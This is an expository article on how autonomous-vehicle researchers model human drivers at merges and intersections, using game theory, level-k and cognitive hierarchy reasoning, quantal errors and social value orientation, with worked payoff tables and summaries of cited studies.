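# Modelling how human drivers differ: reasoning levels and social preferences in driving interactions

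## Why a merging car has to model the other driver

Models of driver interaction describe how two drivers who need the same piece of road settle who goes first. Traffic engineers use them to simulate congestion, and robotics researchers build them into autonomous vehicles, which share the road with people whose intentions sensors cannot observe. Two families of models try to capture how drivers differ. The first gives each driver a depth of reasoning, which is the number of steps of "what will the other do?" that the driver works through. The second gives each driver a weight for how much the driver values the other driver's reward.

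Much of driving does not require a model of another driver's reasoning level or social preferences. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), adopts a definition under which road users interact when the behaviour of at least two of them seems to reflect the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. Drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually do not interact in this sense, because the lights fix the order. At a merge or an unprotected left turn, drivers must settle the order themselves, and they often do so through motion, by edging forward or easing off, rather than with hand gestures or flashing headlights.

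### Predicting first and planning second

In most autonomous driving software, a prediction module forecasts where the surrounding cars will be over the next few seconds, and a planning module then chooses a path around those positions. The forecast does not depend on the plan. In *Deep Structured Reactive Planning*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2021) pointed out that at an intersection, the other vehicle will yield if the autonomous car proceeds and will proceed if the autonomous car yields. No single forecast of the other vehicle is therefore correct until the autonomous car has chosen what to do.

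A planner that works from fixed and uncertain forecasts of other cars may have no perfectly safe action except to do nothing. This can happen with only two cars. In one scenario from *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), two automated cars meet at a narrowing, and each predicts that the other will keep its current speed. Both stop before the shared stretch and stay there. Dense merging can be worse. In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, Isele (2019) studied merges in which the gap is shorter than the merging car. Even an accurate forecast contains no free space in these merges, because the space opens only when somebody makes room. *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (2024) gives the example of people leaving a crowded car park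 after a football game, who manage to merge by cautiously asserting themselves.

Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. An obvious suspect is uncertainty, because forecasts spread out over time until they cover every path. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a thesis about robots among pedestrians, argued that uncertainty has little to do with it. The argument compares a planner that has only a forecast with one that learns the whole future before choosing. The better-informed planner does at least as well on average:

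minimum over plans of E[cost] ≥ E[minimum over plans of cost, with the future known]

If the right-hand side is already too high, better forecasting cannot bring the left-hand side down. The right-hand side is high when people walk shoulder to shoulder, because even their exact future paths leave no gap. Pedestrians still get through such crowds because others shift to let them pass, but a forecast that doesn't account for the robot's effect on people leaves out this shift.

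Trautman then ran a robot through a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology 488 times at peak hours. In their 2020 slides, *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel report that a planner without cooperation was unsafe in 63 percent of 126 runs, compared with 19 percent of 108 runs for one that modelled cooperation. Cars cannot sidestep, so those rates are weak evidence about merging, but the inequality applies to any planner. Trautman and Patel also warn against fixing the planner by assuming that everybody will give way to whatever path the robot picks. That amounts to assuming that the robot controls the crowd, and it makes the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

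In simulated traffic, accounting for the other driver's reactions helped a car merge, but planners that misjudged those reactions collided more often than one that ignored them. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) compared several planners built on the same learned predictor in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. In merges into an adjacent lane, the predict-then-plan version succeeded 37.5 percent of the time. The full planner, which forecast several possible reactions to each of its own candidate plans and updated their probabilities along the way, succeeded 75 percent of the time. (The stated 20 runs cannot produce a rate of 37.5 percent, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact rates.) At an on-ramp, three simpler planners that also considered reactions collided in 15 to 25 percent of runs because they overestimated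 the other car's willingness to yield. Predict-then-plan collided in 10 percent of runs and the full planner in none.

How much this matters depends on the traffic. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) tested different predictors in the same planner. On 30 lane-change scenarios, a forecast that ignored the car's own plan lowered the score by 4.36 points out of 100, mostly because the car made less progress. On a set of hard but less interactive scenarios, the same forecast raised the score by 0.14 points. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) supplied the true future motion of the other cars to existing planners that combine prediction and planning, and planning did not improve. They concluded that those planners made poor use of forecasts and that the common benchmarks contain little real negotiation. The case for modelling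 the other driver therefore rests on situations where drivers compete for a gap, and is weak on an open road.

### The merge as a game

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a reward for each player for every combination of actions. In driving, the reward typically balances travel time, collision risk and smoothness (Lin and Tian, 2025, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*). When a car M needs to merge into a lane where a car T is already driving, M can go or wait, and T can yield or hold its speed. Each cell below gives M's reward, then T's.

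| | T yields | T holds |
|---|---|---|
| **M goes** | 4, 2 | −10, −10 |
| **M waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 4 |

The numbers are illustrative. The worst outcome for both drivers is M going into a gap that T refuses to open. T does best with an undisturbed lane (4), worse when it lets M in (2), and slightly worse still when it slows down for M and M stays put (1). The table covers only the manoeuvre layer, the choice between actions such as go and wait. The trajectory layer covers the exact path and speed of each car.

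A best response is the action that gives a driver the highest payoff, given what the other driver does. M's best response is to go if T yields (4 against 0) and to wait if T holds (0 against −10). T's best response is to yield if M goes (2 against −10) and to hold if M waits (4 against 1). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no driver gains by changing their own choice alone. The table has two in which each driver makes a definite choice, go/yield and wait/hold. M does better in go/yield and T does better in wait/hold, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one will occur.

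In a third equilibrium, the drivers randomise. M goes with probability 1/5 and T yields with probability 5/7, and neither can gain by changing their own probability. This equilibrium is unattractive because M earns 0 on average, no more than by always waiting, and about 6 percent of encounters end in go/hold.

M can also use the 5/7 to decide whether to go. Let q be the probability that T yields if M goes. Going is then worth 4q − 10(1 − q), or 14q − 10, which beats waiting only when q exceeds 5/7, about 71 percent. Suppose a predictor has learned from past traffic that drivers in T's position yield 60 percent of the time, averaged over merging cars that went and merging cars that waited. M calculates that going is worth −1.6, and waits. T sees M waiting and does not yield. But if drivers in T's position yield 90 percent of the time to a car that actually starts to move across, going was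 worth 2.6. M then passed up a good merge by relying on the average, even though the average was accurate.

One way to break the tie is to let one driver move first. In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action and the follower responds after seeing it. If M leads, M earns 4 by going, because T then yields, and 0 by waiting, because T then holds, so M goes. If T leads, T earns 4 by holding, which keeps M out, and 2 by yielding, so T holds. The outcome depends on who leads, but nobody assigns those roles on a real ramp, and if both drivers act as leader they end up in go/hold.

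Leading also helps only if the follower has the right rewards. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) put human participants in an intersection game with an autonomous car. The car earned 2 for proceeding past a driver who stopped, and −8 if both proceeded. But a participant facing a car that proceeded earned 0 for stopping and 1 for driving on. A car that always proceeded would have given participants a reason to drive on, and would have received −8 whenever they did. In the merge table, the same strategy gives M its best result. People also don't always choose their best response. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) keeps the autonomous car as leader but allows for human error by drawing the follower's action from a probability distribution.

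M is missing information about T. The driver type is the set of hidden parameters that distinguish one modelled driver from another. These can include how reliably T picks the better action, but research on driving focuses mostly on how many steps T reasons ahead about M (the reasoning level, in level-k models) and how much M's delay matters to T (social value orientation). Either can move M's estimate of q across the 71 percent threshold.

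### Where the rewards come from

The merge table's rewards are stipulated, but researchers have to estimate those of real drivers, often with inverse reinforcement learning. This method reverses ordinary planning by starting from recorded behaviour and looking for a reward that would make that behaviour a good choice. The analyst picks measurable features of a trajectory, such as speed, distance to the car ahead and harshness of braking, and gives each a weight. Trautman notes that Ziebart and colleagues used the maximum-entropy version to learn how taxi drivers make decisions. In this version, a trajectory becomes exponentially more probable as its weighted score rises: P(trajectory) ∝ exp(weights · features). An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recorded trajectories as probable as it can. The fitted weights show trade-offs, such as how much delay drivers accept to avoid a hard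 stop, but only among the features the analyst included. When there are few recordings, a robot can also provoke informative reactions. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (2023), a leading robot tries to find out which of a finite list of candidate objectives best explains a human follower's behaviour.

### The recordings

Researchers fit and test these models largely on naturalistic data, meaning trajectories from ordinary traffic whose drivers received no instructions. The oldest collection used repeatedly in this literature is Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM). According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*, synchronised cameras filmed two highways and two city streets in California and Georgia in 2005 and 2006, and software extracted each vehicle's position every tenth of a second.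 The highway recordings are the most relevant to merging. The US 101 recording covers 640 metres of a Los Angeles freeway, including an on-ramp and an off-ramp, for 45 minutes of one June morning as congestion built up. The Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) states that existing simulation models tended to overpredict congestion because they left out cooperation between drivers, and the agency's researchers used the recording to build a merging model that included cooperation.

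*The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019) describes ten hours of video recorded by drones flying up to 100 metres above four intersections without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. People usually don't notice a drone at that height, so it should not change how they drive. Bock and colleagues counted more than 11,500 road users, including over 5,000 pedestrians and cyclists. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) lists 13,599 road users in inD and a positional accuracy of about 10 centimetres. The Waterloo dataset contains vehicle tracks from an intersection in Waterloo, Canada.

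### Kinds of evidence

Claims about driver models rest on four kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. A formal argument, such as Trautman's inequality or the equilibria of the merge table, is certain if its assumptions hold, but it does not establish whether people on a ramp satisfy them.

Simulation can show that a planner works against simulated drivers, but the result is only as useful as those drivers are realistic. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, find that popular simulators typically move the surrounding cars by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. A replayed car cannot yield to the planner's car, which was not there when the trajectory was recorded. Rule-following cars do react, but *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that predictors trained on human driving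 could not reliably forecast them, and that assuming constant speed came much closer. A subtler problem arises when the simulated drivers are built with the parameter under study. Mustafa and colleagues varied cooperativeness from run to run, so their simulation guaranteed that a planner good at detecting cooperativeness would have some to detect.

Recorded traffic involves real people and real consequences, but each encounter shows only one cell of the table. When the outcome is go/yield, the recording doesn't show what T would have done if M had waited, or what T expected M to do.

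Experiments with people can fill in the other cells, because the experimenter controls one of the cars and can repeat the encounter with a different choice. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had participants negotiate with a virtual self-driving car, and found that a car programmed to punish bullying while losing as little as possible itself discouraged drivers from bullying it. The weakness of such experiments is that participants who misjudge a virtual car don't risk a real crash.

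## Models of how many steps ahead a driver reasons

In the merge table, M does better by going only if T will yield with a probability above 71 percent, and the payoffs do not give that probability. Level-k models derive it from an assumption about how many steps ahead T reasons. They start with a level-0 rule, the assumed behaviour of a driver who does not reason about other drivers' choices. A driver with reasoning level k best-responds to a driver at level k−1, so a level-1 driver best-responds to level 0 and a level-2 driver best-responds to level 1.

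### Origins in guessing games

The idea comes from experimental economics, where people often fail to play the Nash equilibrium even in simple games. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to pick a number from 0 to 100. The prize went to whoever came closest to 1/2 of the average of all the numbers in some sessions, and 2/3 of the average in others. The only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to pick 0, because at any higher average somebody could do better by going lower. In the first round nobody picked 0, and only 6 percent picked a number below 10.

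Nagel's explanation starts at 50, the average of random guesses. A player who expects the others to average 50 should pick 50p. One who expects the others to pick 50p should pick 50p², and n steps of this reasoning lead to 50pⁿ. When p is 1/2, the first three steps give 25, 12.5 and 6.25. Almost half of the first-round choices were close to step 1 or step 2, and only 6 to 10 percent were at step 3 or beyond. The average in the p = 1/2 sessions was about 27, so the best guess was about 13.5, close to two steps, and reasoning further would not have won the prize. Nagel also cites Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, who found that people in other games reasoned one or two steps or played an equilibrium strategy.

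Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The guesses fell from round to round, but the most common number of steps, counted from the previous round's average, stayed at two, so practice changed the starting point without making people reason more deeply. The course slides *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"* accordingly list level-k among the models of people's "initial responses" to a game. A merge is only partly an initial response, because M has probably never met this particular T but both have merged many times before. The laboratory results are therefore only a reason to try level-k on drivers.

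### Solving the merge level by level

Suppose the level-0 rule is "keep going". A level-0 M goes and a level-0 T holds its speed, whatever the other car does. A level-1 M expects T to hold, so it waits (0 for waiting, −10 for going). A level-1 T expects M to go, so it yields (2 for yielding, −10 for holding). A level-2 M expects T to yield, so it goes (4 for going, 0 for waiting). A level-2 T expects M to wait, so it holds (4 for holding, 1 for yielding).

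When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the level-2 driver goes first without trouble, whether that driver is M or T. Two level-1 drivers both hesitate, so M waits on the ramp while T slows down unnecessarily. Two level-2 drivers crash because each is certain that the other is cautious. The level-k model thus predicts a single outcome where the payoffs alone left two equilibria, but that outcome depends on the drivers' levels, and two drivers of the same level misjudge each other.

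Reasoning further does not help in the merge table, because the levels alternate and never converge. A level-3 driver best-responds to level 2 and so waits or yields, like level 1, and level 4 repeats level 2. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) points out that the procedure need not converge as k grows, but that if it does, it reaches a Nash equilibrium.

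### From the table to simulated traffic

Nan Li, Yildiray Yildiz, Ilya Kolmanovsky and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and Bilkent University, brought level-k into driving because they needed realistic traffic for testing autonomous vehicles. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) simulated a three-lane highway. Each simulated driver observes only its own lane, whether each of five neighbouring cars is close, at a normal distance or far, and whether each is approaching. This gives 3¹¹, or 177,147, distinguishable situations. The driver can keep its speed, accelerate or brake (gently or hard), or change lane to either side. The reward function gives a weight of 10,000 to the penalty for another car entering the driver's safety zone, 5 to speed, and 1 each to headway and effort.

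The level-0 driver brakes when the car ahead is too close or closing in, keeps its speed otherwise, and never changes lane. For the higher levels, nobody can read the best response off a table, because a driver makes many moves in succession among many cars. Li and colleagues found it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in simulation and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. The procedure runs as follows:

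1. Give every surrounding car the level-0 rule and train one driver among them until its average reward settles. The result is the level-1 policy, a complete specification of what to do in each situation.
2. Save that policy unchanged, and put it into every surrounding car.
3. Train a new driver in this traffic. The result is the level-2 policy.

Saving the policy keeps the computation manageable. *Hierarchical Reasoning Game Theory Based Approach for Evaluation and Testing* (2016), a shorter conference paper by the same group, describes this step explicitly. The surrounding cars react to the learner but do not themselves learn, so the learner faces a fixed environment and the game reduces to a series of one-driver problems.

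Li and colleagues then used the simulator to test two existing planning methods, one based on leader-follower games and one on a decision tree. Neither method produced any safety-zone violations among level-0 cars, but both often did in a mix of 10 percent level-0, 60 percent level-1 and 30 percent level-2 drivers. With 20 cars on the road, the decision-tree planner had a violation in 31.8 percent of 200-second runs, and tuning its parameters for safety reduced this only to 27.5 percent. Testing only in passive traffic can therefore make a planner look safer than it would be in mixed traffic. The results do not show how either planner would perform among human drivers, partly because the 10/60/30 mix came from a laboratory experiment on coordination games rather than from road data.

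Intersections without traffic lights called for a different method. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network*, found that the number of possible situations was too large for the earlier kind of training, and computed the best responses by search instead. Every quarter of a second, a driver considers all sequences of four actions and picks the best:

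level-k plan = the action sequence that maximises Σ γᵗ · R(own actions, others' level-(k−1) actions)

Here R is the reward at each step t, and γ, set to 0.8, gives later steps less weight. With six possible actions at each step, there are 6⁴, or 1,296, four-action sequences, each covering one second. The driver carries out the first action and then searches again. At level 2, the program must first predict the other cars' actions by solving the level-1 problem for each of them, which requires everybody's level-0 plan. The amount of computation grows with each level and each additional car. Tian and colleagues therefore did the searching in advance and trained a neural network to reproduce the results, which it did in 97.8 percent of test cases.

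Their simulated drivers behaved much like those in the merge table. Groups of level-1 cars sometimes came to a standstill at a T-junction because each was giving way to the others. Groups of level-2 cars sometimes collided and had the lowest success rate of any combination over 2,000 randomised runs. Mixed groups generally avoided both problems. Unlike the drivers in the table, these drivers reassessed the road four times a second, but they still got stuck or collided because they never revised their assumption about the others' level.

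### What the level-0 rule decides

The pattern of cautious level-1 and assertive level-2 drivers comes from the level-0 rule. If that rule is instead "give way", a level-0 M waits and a level-0 T yields. A level-1 M expects T to yield, so it goes, and a level-1 T expects M to wait, so it does not yield. Two level-1 drivers therefore crash. Two level-2 drivers both hesitate because each expects the other to go.

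| Level-0 rule | Level 0 (M / T) | Level 1 (M / T) | Level 2 (M / T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | goes / holds | waits / yields | goes / holds |
| Give way | waits / yields | goes / holds | waits / yields |
| Choose at random | 50:50 / 50:50 | waits / yields | goes / holds |

Economists usually take the third rule, random choice, as their starting point. It produces the same higher levels as "keep going", because a crash costs so much that a 50 percent chance of one is enough to make a level-1 driver back off. (Going is worth −3 to M, and holding is worth −3 to T against 1.5 for yielding.)

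Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, rejected random choice as unrealistic for drivers and used two other level-0 rules. Under "maxmax", a driver picks the action with the best possible outcome. Under "maxmin", the driver picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Both are level-0 rules because they use only the driver's own rewards and ignore what the other driver wants. Both rules sound reasonable, but they produce opposite behaviour in the merge table. A maxmax driver goes as M and holds as T ("keep going"), while a maxmin driver waits as M and yields as T ("give way"). Switching from one rule to the other therefore turns every cautious level into an assertive one and vice versa.

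The published simulators show the same sensitivity. Tian and colleagues' level-0 driver treats all other cars as stationary obstacles, and so drives as though everyone else will stay out of the way. As a result, their level-1 drivers are cautious, and their level-2 drivers are aggressive and often hard to tell from level 0. On Li and colleagues' highway, level-0 cars never change lane, so a level-1 driver has little reason to watch for cars moving over from neighbouring lanes. A level-2 driver learns among level-1 cars, which do change lane. In one simulated episode, with a clear road ahead and a car close by in the next lane, the level-2 driver was more careful than a level-1 driver and kept its speed where the level-1 driver would have accelerated. Level 2 therefore does not mean aggressive in both simulators, though the level-0 rule may not explain the whole contrast, because they also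 differ in road layout and rewards.

The term "level 2" describes how somebody drives only when the level-0 rule is also specified, so two studies that report the same share of level-2 drivers may be describing quite different traffic. Modellers are free to choose the level-0 rule. Bouton and colleagues start from a hand-written rule for following and changing lanes, with a randomly drawn tendency to yield. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) starts from simple automata, some accommodating and some not.

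### Expecting a mixture of drivers

A level-2 T holds because it is certain that M is level 1. That certainty is hard to justify when T has just met M, and the cognitive hierarchy drops it. In this model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, introduced, a level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The player is right about how common those levels are relative to one another, but overlooks everybody who reasons as deeply or more deeply. If f(h) is the true share of level-h players in the population, a level-k player believes that the share is

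g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)] for h below k, and zero otherwise.

Camerer and colleagues model the true shares of players at each level with a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!, whose single parameter τ is the average number of steps. They argue that each further step puts more strain on working memory, so the ratio of level-k to level-(k−1) players should fall as k rises. In a Poisson distribution, this ratio falls in proportion to 1/k. The median estimate of τ across 24 sets of guessing-game data was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 accounted for results from nearly 100 games, and they suggest 1.5 as a general-purpose figure.

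With τ at 1.5 and the "keep going" rule, f(0) is 22 percent and f(1) is 33 percent. A level-2 T knows of only these two groups, and scales them up to 40 percent level 0, who will go, and 60 percent level 1, who will wait. Its two options are then worth:

- yield: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4
- hold: 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 4 = −1.6

So T yields, whereas the level-2 driver in the level-k model holds. A level-2 M also changes its choice and waits, because going is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6. The mixture matters so much because the penalty for a collision is so large. T should hold only if it believes that M will go less than 20 percent of the time. For a level-2 T to believe that, τ would have to be above 4, far more than the laboratory estimates.

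| Reasoning level | Share of drivers (τ = 1.5) | Level-k (M / T) | Cognitive hierarchy (M / T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | goes / holds | goes / holds |
| 1 | 33% | waits / yields | waits / yields |
| 2 | 25% | goes / holds | waits / yields |
| 3 | 13% | waits / yields | goes / yields |
| 4 | 5% | goes / holds | goes / yields |

The alternation disappears in the cognitive hierarchy. T always yields from level 1 upwards, and from level 3 upwards M expects enough drivers to yield that it goes, although at level 3 the expected payoff from going is only slightly better than from waiting (0.14 against 0). If drivers from this population meet at random, the level-k model predicts that 28 percent of encounters end in go/hold and 23 percent in mutual hesitation, while the cognitive hierarchy predicts 9 percent and 46 percent. No real ramp has crash rates as high as 28 or even 9 percent, because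 drivers can still brake when they see the other car coming. But both calculations use the same population, and a planner would drive very differently depending on which set of figures it relied on.

Camerer and colleagues report that the model in which each player assumes everybody else is exactly one level lower fits laboratory data about as well as their cognitive hierarchy model. They object to it because its players' beliefs get further from the truth as k rises, whereas in the cognitive hierarchy they get closer. It also makes implausible predictions in some games. For example, when firms decide whether to enter a market of limited size, it predicts that odd and even levels do the opposite of each other, much as they do in the merge.

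More direct evidence comes from Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), who tested the assumption itself in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* by asking participants to predict how others had played a set of games. Participants often expected a few people to follow a naive strategy and others to best-respond to it. Because they expected a mixture of levels rather than a single one, the result favours the cognitive hierarchy. However, the participants were not driving, and drivers may not form the same expectations in the two seconds available on a ramp.

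The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models also differ in what a driver can learn during the encounter. In the level-k model, a level-2 T is certain that M is level 1 and will wait. If M starts to move across, T has no other explanation for an event it had given zero probability. In the cognitive hierarchy, T had allowed a 40 percent chance that M is level 0, and can now conclude that M is level 0. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) extends the cognitive hierarchy model to games that unfold over several moves, where players can learn in this way.

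### One level lower, and no higher than two

Most driving models have nevertheless kept the simpler assumption, sometimes despite their names. *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024) presents a "quantal cognitive hierarchy" in which everybody above level 1 treats the other party as exactly one level lower. Bouton and colleagues come closer to a true hierarchy by training each new driver, up to level 5, against a random selection of all the lower levels, each equally likely. They wanted a merging policy that copes with many kinds of traffic, not a description of people. Unusually, the level also determines the task, so drivers at odd levels learn to merge and drivers at even levels learn to keep their lane.

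*CHARMS* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025), a system for simulating highway drivers, is a recent example of the usual approach. It assumes that every driver takes the others to be one level lower, and the paper justifies this with evidence that people are overconfident. Overconfidence is a good reason to think that drivers will overlook others who reason as deeply as they do, and Camerer and colleagues use it for that purpose. But their model and CHARMS already share that feature, and overconfidence does not explain why a driver should also ignore everyone two or more levels lower.

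CHARMS stops at level 2, as do Li and colleagues' simulators and Tian and colleagues' intersection models. The justification in each case is the laboratory finding that people rarely reason further. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which level-3 players hardly ever appear, and CHARMS cites the average of 1.5 steps. That average supports stopping at level 2 less well than it seems to, because in the Poisson distribution behind it, 19 percent of players are at level 3 or above, about twice the proportion that Nagel found at step 3 and beyond.

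The effect of capping the number of levels depends on the model. In the level-k merge, stopping at level 2 loses nothing, because level 3 repeats level 1. In the cognitive hierarchy with the same payoffs, M first decides to merge at level 3, so stopping at level 2 excludes every driver who merges as a result of reasoning. *Act to Reason* (2021) uses a fixed set of levels but has each driver switch between them from moment to moment as the traffic changes.

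In CHARMS, drivers at different levels differ in their social preferences as well as their depth of reasoning. Level-1 drivers care only about their own safety, speed and comfort. Level-2 drivers receive an additional reward when their manoeuvre allows the cars behind to accelerate, with a weight that depends on the driver's social value orientation. There are eight kinds of level-2 driver, ranging from competitive to altruistic, with a fast and a careful variety of each orientation. If a level-2 car makes room for another, the cause may be deeper reasoning or greater generosity, and the design offers no way to separate them. CHARMS uses the Poisson distribution to determine how many cars of each social style are on the road, not to model depth of reasoning.

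In tests with 20 surrounding cars, the CHARMS car collided in 0.4 percent of runs, compared with 2.3 percent for an earlier level-k model. This difference is poor evidence for two-step reasoning because, after the level-by-level training, Wang and colleagues adjusted CHARMS to imitate recorded German highway drivers, a stage the earlier model lacked. The surrounding cars also followed a fixed car-following rule, so they did no reasoning for CHARMS to anticipate.

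### Errors and the precision parameter

So far every driver above level 0 has picked the better action without fail, even when the difference was as small as 0.14. Quantal level-k relaxes this. Drivers still reason in steps, but they make errors, and the errors become rarer as they become costlier. The usual formula is

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(a′)),

where u(a) is the expected reward of action a, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and λ is the driver's precision. At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely. As λ grows very large, the driver approaches a perfect best response.

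For the level-2 T of the cognitive hierarchy, yielding is worth 1.4 and holding −1.6. If λ is 0.5, the probability of yielding is e^0.7 / (e^0.7 + e^−0.8), or 82 percent. At λ = 1 it rises to 95 percent. A level-1 T, who is sure that M will go, has more at stake, since yielding is worth 2 and holding −10. At λ = 0.5, this driver yields 99.8 percent of the time. Although the two drivers are equally precise at this λ, the level-2 driver makes the wrong choice in about one encounter in five or six, and the level-1 driver in about one in 400.

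The errors also affect the level above. A level-2 M goes because it expects a level-1 T to yield, but only if it is at least 71 percent sure. If M believes that T's precision is below about 0.076, it is less sure than that and waits. Two drivers at the same reasoning level can therefore do opposite things because one expects other drivers to make more errors. Modellers have to decide how much their drivers know about each other's errors. Sarkar and Czarnecki's level-1 drivers make errors themselves but assume that level-0 drivers make none. Sarkar and Czarnecki also confine strategic reasoning to the manoeuvre layer, on the grounds that a driver can reason about the other's choice between waiting and turning much more easily than about the many possible paths and speeds.

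The formula doesn't support reading λ as a measure of how careful or competent a driver is, because the value of λ depends on the scale of the rewards. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on λ multiplied by the difference in reward, so doubling all the numbers in the merge table and halving λ gives the same behaviour. An analyst who gets the difference in reward wrong will get λ wrong by the same factor.

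Suppose drivers in T's position yield 82 percent of the time, and an analyst who believes the rewards are 1.4 and −1.6 concludes that λ is 0.5. At least three other explanations would produce the same 82 percent. The drivers may be nearly indifferent between yielding and holding. If they are in no hurry and the true difference in reward is 0.75 instead of 3, their λ is 2, four times the estimate. Or the drivers' goals may differ from one another's. If 18 percent are late for work and always hold while the rest always yield, nobody is making a mistake. Or the model may be missing something, such as a lorry close behind T that makes braking dangerous in some encounters.

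Sarkar and Czarnecki's use of λ illustrates the last case. They estimate it from how much reward drivers appear to give up compared with the model's solution, and when they compare 25 models on the same recorded traffic, they take a higher λ as a sign that a model is closer to what drivers do. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it means that λ reflects both the quality of the model and the behaviour of the driver. An autonomous car needs to distinguish the two. M can only leave more room if T's driver is error-prone, but if the driver is late for work, M may be able to infer this in time from T's speed on the approach. A planner that attributes the variation to random error would not use that information.

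## Models of how much a driver cares about the other

The drivers in the merge table have so far cared only about their own reward. They might yield to avoid a crash, but never to spare somebody else a delay. On real roads, people also make room when they don't have to, and a few close a gap they could have left open without losing anything. Social value orientation (SVO) captures this difference by measuring how much a person values somebody else's reward relative to their own. Social psychologists developed it decades before anybody applied it to driving.

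### How psychologists measure it

In 1968, David Messick and Charles McClintock studied people playing two-person games. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this early work identified three common aims: a good result for both players, a good result for oneself, and a better result than the other player's. A player's moves in an ordinary game do not cleanly reveal the aim, because they also depend on what the player expects the other to do. In tests of SVO, the participant therefore decides alone how to divide something of value with a stranger. In the laboratory, this separates SVO from reasoning level, because the participant does not need to predict what anyone else will do.

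Wim Liebrand published one such test, the ring measure, in 1984, and he and McClintock described a computerised version in 1988. According to the reference page *Ring Measure of Social Values*, participants make 24 choices between two pairs of amounts. One choice offers either $14.50 for the participant and −$3.90 for the other person, or $13.00 and −$7.00. The $13.00 option is worse for both, so it appeals only to somebody who would give up $1.50 to make the other person lose another $3.10. The chosen amounts are added up separately for the participant and the other person, and the two totals define an angle.

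Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced the slider measure, which has six main items. Each item is a line of possible divisions between two of these four points:

- altruistic: 50 for oneself, 100 for the other
- prosocial: 85 each
- individualistic: 100 for oneself, 50 for the other
- competitive: 85 for oneself, 15 for the other

Joining four points in every possible way takes six lines. The participant marks a preferred point on each line, and the score is

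SVO angle = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)].

The four points lie on a circle centred on 50 and 50, so the formula subtracts 50 from each average. A participant who always keeps as much as possible, and gives as much as possible when this doesn't reduce what they keep, picks the individualistic point on three lines, the prosocial point on two and the competitive point on one. The averages are 92.5 kept and 55.8 given, so the angle is arctan(5.8/42.5), or 7.8°. This was the most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample.

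The six lines do not cover the circle evenly, so a perfect altruist scores 61.4° and a perfect competitor −16.3°. Murphy and colleagues set the boundaries between types halfway between neighbouring ideal scores. Participants who score between −12.04° and 22.45° count as individualistic, and those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial. When people took both tests twice, their scores were more consistent on the slider than on the ring measure, although they repeated the slider after one week and the ring measure after two.

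### The angle as a weight on rewards

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought SVO into driving models. A driver with angle φ maximises

g = cos φ · own reward + sin φ · other's reward.

Suppose that T's choice settles who goes first in the merge. If T eases off, M sees this and goes, which gives T 2 and M 4. If T holds its speed, M waits, which gives T 4 and M 0. T therefore yields when

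2 cos φ + 4 sin φ > 4 cos φ,

which means that tan φ must exceed 1/2, or φ must exceed about 26.6°. The four named types come out as follows.

| Type | φ | Weight on own / other's reward | g if T yields | g if T holds | T's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 / 1 | 4 | 0 | yields |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.24 | 2.83 | yields |
| Individualistic | 0° | 1 / 0 | 2 | 4 | holds |
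| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 / −0.71 | −1.41 | 2.83 | holds |

The types are only landmarks on a continuous scale. A driver at 20° cares somewhat about M but still holds.

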